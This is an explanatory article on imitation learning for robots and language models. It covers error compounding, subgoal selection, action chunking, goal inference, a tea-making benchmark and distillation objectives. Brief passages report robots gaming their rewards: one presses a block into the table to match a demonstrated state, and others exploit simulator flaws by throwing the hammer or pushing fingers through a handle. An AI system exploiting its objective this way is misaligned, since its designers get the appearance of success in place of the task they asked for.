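This changes the bound to ueT, where e is the error rate in the policy's own situations and u is the largest number of extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator could always recover within three steps, the bound for e = 0.01 and T = 100 would be 3 mistakes instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and DAgger then has no guaranteed advantage. DAgger also takes much more of the demonstrator's time.

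### When longer tasks need no extra demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an imitator can often avoid the quadratic penalty without further help from the demonstrator. They analyze how well a policy performs after training on a given number of complete demonstrations, instead of assuming a given error rate per step.

In a simplified case, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a million candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. Training rejects any candidate that disagrees with a demonstration at any step. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator in at least 2% of complete runs has at most a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of surviving 1,000 demonstrations, less than two in a billion. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore below 0.2%, so the policy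 the learner ends up with will almost certainly follow the demonstrator from start to finish in at least 98% of runs. This holds whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000, because the calculation does not involve the run length T.

In the other 2% of runs, the policy may fail completely. The total penalty is no larger for longer tasks if each run is scored only as a success or failure, but it grows in proportion to the task's length, T, if every wrong step is penalized.

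This is consistent with the earlier bound. A policy that makes at least one mistake in 2% of runs can have a per-step error rate e as low as 0.02/T, which makes eT² only 0.02T. Holding e at 1% regardless of task length assumes that longer runs are more likely to contain a mistake.

Foster and colleagues prove their results for policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. For demonstrators who act consistently, the guaranteed loss depends on the length of the task as follows:

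| What determines the score | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed maximum for the whole task | No growth | Proportional to T |
| Every step counts | Proportional to T | Proportional to T² |

If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step counts, quadratic growth can return even with a single policy, though not if mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

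Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, using trained policies as demonstrators. With the same number of demonstrations, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks, and in the game they did slightly better. But the guarantees assume that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can choose from. This is easier to arrange with a software demonstrator than with a person, who may act on things the robot's sensors don't record. The researchers still think the instability others have seen in behavioural cloning is probably real.

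### Actions on a continuous scale

Rejecting every policy that disagrees with a demonstration works when actions either match or don't, as with chess moves or words. It fails for steering angles because no learner will reproduce an angle of 10 degrees to infinitely many decimal places. Since every action is slightly wrong, the learner's success depends on whether the resulting deviations grow or shrink.

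Suppose a robot's gripper is 0.1 mm off course. If the deviation shrinks by 10% at every step, it soon becomes negligible, and even if the robot makes a new 0.1 mm error at each step, the total never exceeds 1 mm. If the initial deviation instead grows by 10% at every step, it reaches about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem easy to control. In their main result, the demonstrator and the imitator both have smooth, predictable policies, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is.

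The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own demonstrator, whose reactions would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not match the demonstrator's actions. To imitate well, the learner has to react, and whichever way it reacts, it destabilizes one of the systems.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every robot will fail. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions and did not get worse over longer tasks. The proof doesn't apply to policies that switch abruptly between actions, choose them with a randomness that depends strongly on the situation, or take account of more than the current state. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent the problem. If disturbances grow when nobody is in control, as with a pole balanced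 on a hand, changing the learning method is not enough, and the demonstrations have to be more varied.

### Aiming for states

A robot can also match the demonstrator's states and find its own actions. Suppose the demonstrator walks east along a straight line and the robot has strayed half a metre to the north. Copying the demonstrator's action would keep the robot half a metre off course, whereas aiming for the demonstrator's next position would bring it back to the line.

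*State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to robots whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's. One neural network learns from the demonstrations to predict which state should come next. Another, called an inverse model, learns from the robot's own movements which action takes it from one state to another. The robot also earns a reward for spending time in states common in the demonstrations. That reward alone doesn't capture speed or order, because a robot that runs ten slow strides passes through much the same postures as one that runs a hundred fast ones. The next-state predictions provide that information.

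The demonstrations came from two standard simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a jointed "swimmer", and the imitators had altered bodies. The scores measure how well each imitator moved.

| Imitator's body | Behavioural cloning | State alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ant with shorter front legs | 1,042 | 3,306 |
| Ant with twice the density and motor gearing | 551 | 5,608 |
| Ant with a tenth of the density | 4,937 | 4,335 |
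| Swimmer with altered segment lengths | 249 | 288 |
| Swimmer with 2.5 times the density | 256 | 286 |
| Swimmer with a twentieth of the density | 278 | 343 |

Copying actions failed badly on the heavy ant but worked slightly better than matching states on the light one. Action copying can therefore still work in a different body, depending on what the demonstrator's actions do there. The comparison is not entirely fair, because state alignment let the robot practise and behavioural cloning didn't. But GAIL, which also includes practice and rewards the robot for matching states and actions together, scored below zero on all three ants.

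In another test, the demonstrator was a point moving through a maze, and the imitator was the ant. The two shared no limbs or actions, so Liu and colleagues matched only their positions on the floor. After a million training steps, the ant reached the far side of the maze in 80% of attempts.

### Skipping states that are out of reach

State alignment works only if the robot can reach the demonstrated states or get close to them. *To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a system for cases where it can't, called selective imitation learning from observations (SILO). SILO receives a demonstration as a list of states without actions and chooses which states to use as subgoals, whereas the programmers of chessworld fixed the subgoals in advance.

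SILO has two policies. The high-level policy picks one of the next five states in the demonstration. The low-level policy then moves the robot until the object it is handling is within 2 cm of its position in that state, taking as many actions as it needs. The high-level policy then chooses again, starting from the state just reached. A slow robot can therefore follow a fast demonstrator, and if an obstacle blocks the next three states, the robot can aim for the fourth.

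SILO learns from rewards which demonstrated states the robot can't reach. The high-level policy gets 1 point each time the robot reaches the chosen subgoal. If the robot fails, the attempt ends, and the policy gets no points for that subgoal or any later ones. The policy therefore scores highest by getting the robot to as many demonstrated states as possible and never choosing one it can't reach.

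At first, the robot reaches hardly any subgoals, so it gets little reward to learn from. SILO addresses this with hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the robot reached by accident as if it had been the goal. If the robot aims for one spot but pushes the block to another, the low-level policy still learns from the attempt how to get a block to the second spot.

Suppose the last subgoal was state i of the demonstration. The high-level policy chooses the state g with the highest value of:

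> γ^(g − i − 1) × Q(g)

Q(g) is its estimate of the points it will earn from then on if it chooses g. The discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.99, and its exponent is the number of states that choosing g would skip. The next state therefore keeps its full value, and each skipped state lowers the value by about 1%.

In an invented example, the robot has reached state 3 of 10, and an obstacle covers states 4, 5 and 6.

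| Possible subgoal | Points still to come, Q | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.97 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.96 | 2.88 |

The robot aims for state 7, and would do so even without the discount factor, because skipping that state loses a point. The factor matters when the estimates are inaccurate. If the policy wrongly estimated 4.02 points for state 8, the discount would still keep state 7 slightly ahead. With an estimate of 4.1, the robot would skip state 7 needlessly. A discount factor of 0.99 discourages skipping only slightly, and most of the incentive to follow the demonstration closely comes from the points.

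Lee and colleagues tested SILO on four tasks, in each of which the robot could not reach part of the demonstration:

- **Pushing a block in simulation:** one robot arm demonstrated, and a different one had to imitate it with an obstacle in the way.
- **Picking up and placing a block in simulation:** the demonstrator moved the block in a wide curve that went beyond the imitator's reach.
- **Assembling furniture in simulation:** the parts moved by themselves in the demonstration, and the imitator had to move them with a cursor that couldn't go everywhere they had gone.
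- **Pushing a real block:** a person pushed the block by hand, and then the researchers glued an obstacle to the table.

They compared SILO with a version that always aimed for the next demonstrated state and one that picked at random from the next five. An attempt succeeded if it reached the last state of the demonstration. The figures in brackets are the share of demonstrated states that the robot reached.

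| Task | Always the next state | Random choice | SILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated | 0% (42%) | 13% (17%) | 70% (50%) |
| Picking and placing | 0% (68%) | 23% (57%) | 95% (81%) |
| Furniture | 0% (30%) | 10% (20%) | 40% (41%) |
| Pushing, real | Not tested | 10% (20%) | 25% (50%) |

The zeros in the second column come from the design of the tasks, because a robot that has to reach every state fails if one is out of reach. They don't show that matching a demonstration closely is a bad idea in general. The comparison with random choice is more informative, since both versions could skip states. In picking and placing, 238 of the 245 failures with random choice came from selecting a state outside the robot's range. Skipping a few states also let SILO reach more of the demonstrated states overall than either alternative.

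The evidence from the real robot is much weaker. In only 20 test demonstrations, SILO succeeded about five times and random choice twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The successes also tended to be in demonstrations that ended well away from the obstacle.

Lee and colleagues also varied how many upcoming demonstrated states the high-level policy could choose from. With five to choose from, it could skip at most four, which was enough for the original picking task. They then shortened the robot's reach so that the policy had to skip between five and nine states, and let it choose from the next ten. It learned about as well as before but needed roughly 2,000 more steps of practice because it had more choices to try.

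A robot can match a demonstrated state without doing what the designer intended. In the picking task, a robot that always had to aim for the next state learned to press the block into the table until the block popped up. This raised the block slightly, as in the second demonstrated state, but the robot had not grasped it and could not carry it any further.

SILO also does not distinguish states that matter from those that don't. It earns a point for every state it reaches, so on a puzzle box it would copy the useless steps, as the children did, if it could perform them. It also skips necessary states that it cannot reach. For example, a painting robot that checked only the position of its brush would skip dipping it in a paint pot beyond its reach, then move the dry brush over the wall.

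### Letting an error tolerance set the number of subgoals

Unlike SILO, which chooses its subgoals while it is working, waypoint extraction chooses them before training begins, using only the shape of the demonstrated movement. In a 2023 method by Lucy Shi and colleagues, the designer sets an error tolerance, and the computer finds the fewest points whose connecting straight lines stay within that distance of the demonstrated path. The robot then learns to predict the next waypoint, and a controller moves it there.

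In an invented example, a gripper crosses 40 cm of table and rises 2 cm in the middle to clear a book. The recording also contains tremors of about 2 mm.

| Tolerance | Subgoals | What the robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 1: the end | A straight line into the book |
| 1 cm | 2: the top of the rise and the end | The path over the book |
| 1 mm | Dozens | The path over the book and the tremors |

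Someone has to choose the tolerance, which then determines the number of subgoals, k. But the tolerance is a distance in centimetres, so it selects bends by their size, whether or not they matter. If the rise had been an accident and the tremor a deliberate shake to loosen a lid, any tolerance small enough to keep the shake would also keep the rise.

Spacing waypoints further apart can lower the worst-case bound on errors. Suppose 10 waypoint decisions, each covering 10 steps, replace the 100 actions of a task. With an error rate of 1% per decision, the bound is 0.01 × 10² = 1 wrong decision, which affects 10 steps instead of 100. In general, if each decision covers m steps, the worst-case number of affected steps is eT²/m. Waypoints therefore give a lower bound as long as the error rate for predicting a waypoint is less than m times the rate for predicting a single action. This assumes that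 the controller is reliable between waypoints, which is reasonable when a gripper moves through empty air, but less so when it is pushing a plug into a socket.

### Why matching the hand's motion is not enough

Contact causes problems even when the subgoals are very close together. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Prehensile Dexterity by Imitating and Emulating State-only Observations*, trained a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail, carry a ball to a target and open a door with a latch. The demonstrator was a trained policy with the same hand, so the bodies matched. For each task, the imitator received 200 recordings of how the hand and the object moved, but not the commands sent to the hand.

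Tracking the demonstrator's hand movements succeeded in 28% of attempts with the hammer, 34.5% with the ball and 10.5% with the door, probably because recorded positions don't include force. The controller in these experiments pushes harder the further the hand is from its target. If the target is the observed position of a fingertip resting on the ball, the robot's fingertip reaches it and then hardly presses. To grip the ball, the robot has to aim for a point slightly inside it, which the demonstrator's fingertip never reached.

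Han and colleagues' system, CIMER, first learns from the recordings how the hand and the object should move. It then practices, adjusting the hand's targets by trial and error. It earns rewards for keeping both the hand and the object close to the learned movements, with a bonus when the object is especially close.

| Method | Hammer | Ball | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the demonstrator's hand | 28% | 34.5% | 10.5% |
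| Tracking hand movements learned from the recordings | 32% | 35.5% | 10.5% |
| CIMER, after practice | 93% | 96% | 76% |

The improvement depended on the reward as well as on practice. When Han and colleagues rewarded the robot only for matching the hand's motion, it improved little or not at all. When the reward also covered the object's motion, the robot learned to grip the ball more firmly and to hit the nail harder and closer to its centre. At the door, it learned to turn one way first and then swing back to gain momentum for the handle. To do this, it had to adjust the movement of the whole hand as well as the fingers and palm. Without that adjustment, it succeeded at the door only 46.5% of the time.

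The hand's motion was still useful as a starting point. Two other methods, which relied more on task-specific rewards, exploited flaws in the simulator by throwing the hammer, bouncing the ball off the table and pushing the fingers through the door handle. CIMER's movements were more realistic, which Han and colleagues attribute to the demonstrated motion it started from. But the other methods differed from CIMER in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hand's motion. No one had tried CIMER on a physical robot either.

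### Planning several actions at once

Many successful robots of the past few years use behavioural cloning with some additions, rather than choosing subgoals as SILO does. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, name three additions that seem essential: carefully selected demonstrations, action chunking, and generative models such as diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action.

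In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing the robot's state again. This doesn't make the imitation coarser in Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's sense, because the robot still tries to match every demonstrated action.

Zhang and colleagues prove that checking less often, by executing actions in sufficiently long chunks, prevents errors from growing exponentially if disturbances die away by themselves. An imitator that reacts wrongly to its own small deviations can make them larger, and reacting more often gives it more chances to do so. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the system's natural stability reduces the deviation.

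To see the effect of chunk length, suppose the robot starts 1 mm off course. Each time it checks its state, it reacts badly and its deviation grows by 30%. On all other steps, the deviation shrinks by 10%.

| Actions per chunk | Effect of one chunk on the deviation | Deviation after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies it by 1.3 | 543 mm |
| 2 | Multiplies it by 1.17 | 6.6 mm |
| 4 | Multiplies it by 0.95 | 0.7 mm |
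| 8 | Multiplies it by 0.62 | 0.2 mm |

These invented figures leave out the disadvantages of long chunks. The robot has to predict further ahead, and if someone moves the cup it is reaching for, it won't respond until the chunk ends.

Simchowitz and colleagues varied chunk length in a simulation of one of the difficult systems from their proof. Ordinary behavioural cloning went far off course. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But sending no commands, or random ones, eventually left the system closer to where it should be than any learned policy did. The researchers had chosen a system that settles on its own, and they measured only how far it strayed in one direction, so the experiment tested stability rather than how well a robot would do a useful job.

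If disturbances grow by themselves, chunks don't help, because the robot wouldn't correct a deviation as it got worse. For these systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the demonstrator slightly off course, so the recordings show how to get back. In simulations of a running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods such as DAgger, which have to consult the demonstrator repeatedly.

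Many robot arms meet the condition for chunking because the policy specifies where the gripper should go next, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and corrects small disturbances on the way. Each "action" is a target position. A policy that clones these actions therefore gives the gripper a long series of closely spaced subgoals, even though its designers describe it as copying what the demonstrator did.

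## Robots that must infer how much to copy

SILO's designers decided that the robot should match the positions of objects, so it chose only which positions to skip. A robot that learns a task from a video may also have to work out what kind of match the demonstrator wants, and a single video isn't enough to tell.

Suppose a robot watches a video of a person taking a tea bag from the right of a cup and putting it in the hot water. The video fits at least three instructions, "make this motion", "put this tea bag in this cup" and "make tea". In an identical kitchen, all three lead to the same behaviour. If the robot's tea bag is on the left, repeating the motion would miss it, but the other two instructions still lead to the same behaviour. If the robot has only a jar of loose tea, "make tea" is the only instruction it can follow.

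Lopes and colleagues point out that a learner often can't tell whether to copy an action, its outcome or the reason for it. To decide, a robot needs information beyond a single demonstration, such as more demonstrations, an assumption about how people choose their actions, or experience with other tasks.

### Copying what stays the same

Billard, Epars and colleagues (2004), in *Discovering optimal imitation strategies*, assumed that the features that matter are the ones that stay the same when someone repeats a task. A demonstrator moved coloured boxes around a table five times, and a computer recorded which box he moved, in which direction and with which hand. For each feature, it calculated the share of movements that had the most common value. These shares, scaled to add up to 1, became the weights in the robot's dissimilarity measure.

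Here is a simplified, invented example:

| Demonstration | Box | Direction | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Left | Left |
| 2 | Green | Right | Right |
| 3 | Green | Left | Right |
| 4 | Green | Forwards | Right |
| 5 | Green | Backwards | Left |
| Share of the most common value | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The robot should therefore give the most weight to moving the green box. After the first demonstration alone, every share would be 1 and every weight a third, so the robot would treat the three features as equally important.

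The weight for the hand is too high. With only two hands, the share of demonstrations that use the more common one can't fall below a half, even if the demonstrator picks a hand at random. With the eight directions in the original experiment, the share for the most common direction could fall to an eighth. Calinon, Guenter and Billard corrected this in *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot* by giving the hand a weight of zero if the demonstrator used both hands equally often.

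Billard and colleagues' system identified the demonstrator's strategy correctly, though none of the tasks had more than three steps. The method depends on the demonstrator varying whatever doesn't matter. A right-handed person might use the right hand five times out of five even if either hand would work, and the robot would infer that using the right hand was essential.

Calinon and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave a small humanoid robot the test in which children copy an adult who reaches across her body to touch a dot. The demonstrator made each movement five times in much the same way, so nearly all the features received high weights. But the robot couldn't match every feature because its arm was too short to reach across its body to the dot. When the features had equal priority, the robot made the crossed movement and missed the dot.

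When the researchers then gave the highest priority to the distance between the hand and the dot, the robot touched the dot with the nearer hand, as children often do. Without the dots, the crossed movement scored best again. This reproduces the children's behaviour but doesn't explain where their priorities come from, because the researchers had set the robot's priorities themselves. They concluded that a robot would need feedback or explicit teaching to learn such priorities.

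### Inferring what the demonstrator wants

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward function, which assigns a value to each situation, and learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A robot can then pursue the same reward by a method that suits its own body.

In the version that Lopes and colleagues describe, the learner assumes that the demonstrator usually chooses the best action but sometimes doesn't. The probability of choosing action a is:

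> e^(ηQ(a)) ÷ (the sum of e^(ηQ(b)) for every available action b)

Q(a) is the reward the demonstrator can expect after choosing action a. The number η (eta) sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the best action, and when η is zero, every choice is random.

Suppose someone makes a drink with a tea bag. She might want any hot drink, tea of any kind, or tea from a bag. Let a drink she wants be worth 1 and any other drink 0, let η be 3, and let the three goals be equally likely beforehand. How likely each goal is after her choice depends on what else was on the table:

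| Other options on the table | Any hot drink | Tea of any kind | Tea from a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Coffee | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| Coffee and loose tea | 19% | 28% | 53% |

A robot that watches a woman make a drink with a tea bag can learn nothing about her goal from that choice if the tea bag was her only option. If she also had coffee and loose tea, the robot has some reason to think the bag matters. Gergely and colleagues suggested that infants reason similarly about an adult who lights a lamp with her head when her hands are free. Lopes and colleagues simulated that experiment with a learner that combined its own preferences, the observed effect and the inferred goal. The learner was more likely to switch to using a hand when the simulated teacher's hands were occupied, but the researchers had to choose the weight of each influence.

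The inference could easily be wrong. The person may have picked the tea bag because it was nearer, a reason that none of the three goals includes. Many reward functions also fit the same behaviour equally well. Adding 10 to the value of every drink leaves all the probabilities in the example unchanged, and if every drink is worth nothing, every choice is equally good. Lopes and colleagues therefore call goal inference ill-posed, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine a single answer. The learner has to rely partly on how likely it considered each goal beforehand.

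The designer also decides how to describe the possible situations. If the description records only whether the cup contains tea, the robot can't represent a preference for tea bags. In one of Lopes and colleagues' experiments, a robot learned to drop boxes into a container, tap small balls off a table and touch large balls. It worked out the correct rule even though the demonstration left out one situation and showed the wrong action in another. But the researchers had already given it a list of 17 possible states and the probable effects of its actions.

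Designers can decide in advance how much a robot copies, so that it doesn't have to infer this. *Robotic Imitation of Human Actions* (Spisak, Kerzel and Wermter, 2024) describes a robot that plans its actions from a single video of a person moving objects on a table. One AI model finds when the person grasps and releases an object, and another finds where the objects are. The robot then picks up the object and puts it down in the corresponding places, always using the same kind of grip. It needs only one video because its designers have already decided that the order and the places matter but the person's grip doesn't.

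### Four scenes for one tea-making video

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-level benchmark for robots that have to adapt what they see in a human video to their own surroundings. In the main example, the video shows a person making tea with a tea bag, and the robot's scene differs more from the video at each level.

| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot can still match |
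|---|---|---|
| 0: trajectory | The same tea bag in the same place | The movement |
| 1: object end state | The tea bag is in front instead of on the right | The final state of the objects |
| 2: semantic task | Loose tea instead of a tea bag | Making tea |
| 3: purpose | Matcha powder instead of a tea bag or leaves | Making a drink, by mixing instead of steeping |

The same human video can serve at all four levels because only the robot's scene changes between them. The robot receives the video and its own camera images, but is not told the level. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, the levels differ in what the measure d compares, not in the number of subgoals k.

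According to Zhou and colleagues, a 2025 method called RHyME deals with increasing differences between the demonstrator's body and the robot's while the scene stays the same. *The Imitator Game* instead varies the scene and keeps the difference between the bodies roughly constant.

The levels describe how closely a robot could copy the demonstration, but the success rates don't measure how closely it did. At level 0, Zhou and colleagues expect the robot to reproduce the movement, yet they count an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task. The success rates therefore test whether a robot can copy less when it has to, but a robot that always achieved the demonstration's purpose in its own way could succeed at every level. Human judges also scored the quality of each imitation from 0 to 10, and this score could reflect differences in movement.

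The benchmark includes more than 20,000 paired episodes, each of which combines a human video with a robot performing the corresponding task. About 11,700 episodes use real robots, and the rest are simulations. They cover more than 50 tasks from homes, supermarkets, restaurants, logistics, hospitals and laboratories. Zhou and colleagues trained nine AI models, some in several versions, and tested four of them on a real robot with two arms:

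- **XSkill** matches the video to skills learned from both human and robot videos.
- **ACT** and **Diffusion Policy** combine a numerical summary of the video with what the robot's camera sees.
- **π0.5** receives a written description of the video instead of the video itself.

Ten volunteers watched the human video alongside two robot attempts in the same scene, without knowing the level or which models had produced the attempts. They marked each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, and only full successes count in the success rates. Only one person judged each screen, but most attempts appeared on several screens, which different people judged. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed.

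### A fall at the last level

The main comparison used five new tasks. Each model first trained on 15, 30 or 45 other tasks, then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. The success rates below are from the real robot, averaged over the three amounts of training.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
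| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is having to use a different kind of object for the same purpose. The average success rates fit this, but XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of the fall between the last two levels. Without XSkill, the average falls only from 33% to 29%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. ACT's success rate hardly changes across the four levels.

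Each model made 75 attempts at each level, with five attempts at each of five tasks for each of three amounts of training. XSkill went from about 42 successes to 22, a fall of 27 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 42. The true uncertainty is greater because the attempts involve only five tasks, each with a single substitute object at this level. One unusually awkward object could lower a model's score by as much as 20 points.

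On the five tasks that the models had already trained on, average success on the real robot was 54%, 55%, 54% and 39% across the four levels. From the third level to the fourth, XSkill's success rate fell only from 63% to 57%, while the average of the other three models fell from about 51% to 33%. The last level was therefore harder in both sets of tasks, though different models had the most trouble in each.

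Training on more tasks didn't remove the difference between levels 0 and 3. When the number of training tasks increased from 15 to 45, average success on the new tasks rose from 34% to 48% at level 0 and from 23% to 36% at level 3.

The pattern was different in simulation, where success on the trained tasks was 62%, 57%, 48% and 63%, making level 2 the hardest. Zhou and colleagues point out that level 2 also required the robot to use its other arm, while at level 3 the robot could often handle the substitute much like the original object. If they are right, a different kind of object lowers success mainly when the robot has to handle it differently.

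### New tasks without robot demonstrations

The abstract of *The Imitator Game* reports that every model had a success rate below 13% on new tasks in the zero-shot condition, where the robot sees the human video but has had no robot demonstrations of the task. This figure comes from simulation, where the best model reached 13%. Three of the four models did much better on the real robot.

| Model | Simulation, scored automatically | Real robot, judged by people |
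|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 10% | 29% |
| ACT | 2% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 7% | 19–25%, depending on training |
| π0.5 | 9% | About 4% |

Both tests used the same models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. But the robots and training data differed, and people may have accepted attempts that the automatic test would have rejected. Human and automatic scores for the same simulated attempts had a correlation of 0.86, but that doesn't rule out leniency, because the correlation would be perfect if people scored every model 15 points higher than the automatic test did. It is also unclear how the volunteers came to judge the zero-shot attempts on the real robot, because Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the 5,000 real-robot comparisons doesn't include any.

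Averaged over the three amounts of training, real-robot success without demonstrations was 21% at level 0, 21% at level 1, 17% at level 2 and 22% at level 3. Success did not drop at level 3, even though the robot had no demonstrations of the new task to fall back on. We might expect a larger drop without them if inferring the purpose were the main difficulty at that level. But success was low at every level, so problems with basic movements may have hidden the effect of changing the object.

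The three models that used the video improved as they trained on more tasks, while π0.5 stayed at about 4%. This suggests that the video gave the robot something the written description didn't, although the models also differed in other ways. Using video didn't ensure success on new tasks, however. In simulation, UniSkill, a 2025 method that learns skills by predicting how a video continues, succeeded on 75% of attempts at trained tasks but only 7% at new ones.

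### Misunderstanding the task or mishandling the object

The four levels measure how much the robot's scene differs from the video, so a robot can fail at level 3 for several reasons. A robot given matcha may not realize that it would serve the purpose, or it may realize this but spill the powder.

The ten robot demonstrations make the main comparison a weak test of inference. The amount of training was the same at every level, and each task had only one substitution per level. A robot may therefore have practised with the same kind of substitute it was tested on, and could have learned what to do from the robot demonstrations without inferring anything from the human video.

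The results for π0.5 also suggest that difficulty inferring a task's purpose isn't the whole explanation. π0.5 didn't have to infer the purpose from the video, because its written descriptions stated it and a person checked each one. Its success still fell from 37% at level 2 to 28% at level 3. However, it had to work out how the new object could serve that purpose, and the descriptions also included the original movements, which might have misled it.

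Many failures on the real robot involved basic handling. Grippers closed too early, stopped too high or let go at the wrong time, and a thin spoon often slipped out. When the task was to put a remote control into a box, robots at level 3 sometimes put it in the wrong place, which could be a misunderstanding. At other times they didn't lift it high enough, or they let go before reaching the substitute container.

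The simulation also recorded how many subgoals each robot completed. For pouring from a kettle, the subgoals were to reach the handle, lift the kettle, move it over the cup and tilt it. If we assume that every successful attempt completed all its subgoals, we can estimate the average share of subgoals completed in the failed attempts. We subtract the success rate from the subgoal rate and divide by the failure rate.

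| Model and task | Full success | Subgoals completed | Estimated subgoals completed in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained tasks | 81% | 93% | 63% |
| ACT, new tasks after ten demonstrations | 84% | 88% | 25% |
| ACT, new tasks without demonstrations | 2% | 13% | 11% |
| XSkill, trained tasks | 79% | 91% | 57% |
| XSkill, new tasks after ten demonstrations | 73% | 82% | 33% |
| XSkill, new tasks without demonstrations | 10% | 25% | 17% |

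On trained tasks, failed attempts completed more than half of their subgoals on average. These robots were usually doing the right task and made a mistake along the way. On new tasks without demonstrations, failed attempts completed fewer than one subgoal in five. A robot that fails this early may have reached for the wrong object or failed to pick up the right one, and the subgoal rate doesn't show which. These figures also can't explain the fall at level 3 on the real robot, because Zhou and colleagues recorded subgoals only in simulation.

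They also tested whether the robots used the human video at all, by replacing it with a video of an unrelated task. In simulated versions of the trained tasks, ACT's success fell from 81% to 30%, and Diffusion Policy's fell from 67% to zero. Both models therefore used the video to identify the task, though ACT could sometimes infer the task from the scene alone. But identifying the task doesn't require working out which parts of the demonstration to keep.

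A similar swap could help distinguish trouble inferring what to copy from trouble handling the matcha. The robot would always have matcha in front of it, but it would watch a video of a person steeping a tea bag in half of the attempts and mixing matcha in the other half. If it succeeded much more often with the matcha video, it would be having trouble adapting the tea-bag demonstration. If it failed equally often with both, it probably couldn't handle the matcha well enough, even when shown exactly what to do.

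## Language models trained on worked solutions or on answers alone

Robots that watched the tea-making video often failed because they dropped the spoon. Language models don't have this problem, because their demonstrations and imitations are both text. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer a maths or programming problem, so a worked solution can serve as a demonstration, and engineers can choose how much of it the model has to match. They call the imitator the student and the demonstrator, which is often a more capable model, the teacher.

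### One multiplication, three objectives

In token-level training, the student receives the problem and the beginning of the teacher's solution, and has to predict the teacher's next token. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, give the quantity that this training makes as small as possible. For a solution of n tokens, it is:

> −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) − … − log p(yₙ)

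Here p(y₁) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's first token, p(y₂) is the probability it assigns to the second given the first, and so on. This is behavioural cloning with text, and k can be in the thousands. As in other behavioural cloning, errors can compound once the student writes alone.

In both step-level and answer-level training, the student writes its own solution. In step-level training, a person or another model scores each step, and the student is trained to maximize the average score. In answer-level training, a program checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

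Suppose the problem is 17 × 6, and the teacher writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102". The student usually starts with 20 × 6, so it gives the teacher's "10" a probability of 20%, but it gives "42" a probability of 90% and "102" a probability of 95%. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so these three tokens add 1.61, 0.11 and 0.05. Over 90% of their combined penalty is for preferring a different method that works just as well.

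The other two objectives score the student's own writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a common way to train on such scores. The student attempts a problem several times. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The table applies this method to four invented attempts.

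| Student's attempt | Sound steps | Result with step rewards | Right answer | Result with answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102 | 3 of 3 | +0.90 | Yes | +0.58 |
| 20 × 6 = 120, 3 × 6 = 18, 120 − 18 = 102 | 3 of 3 | +0.90 | Yes | +0.58 |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, 60 + 48 = 108 | 2 of 3 | −0.30 | No | −1.73 |
| 10 × 6 = 61, 7 × 6 = 41, 61 + 41 = 102 | 1 of 3 | −1.51 | Yes | +0.58 |

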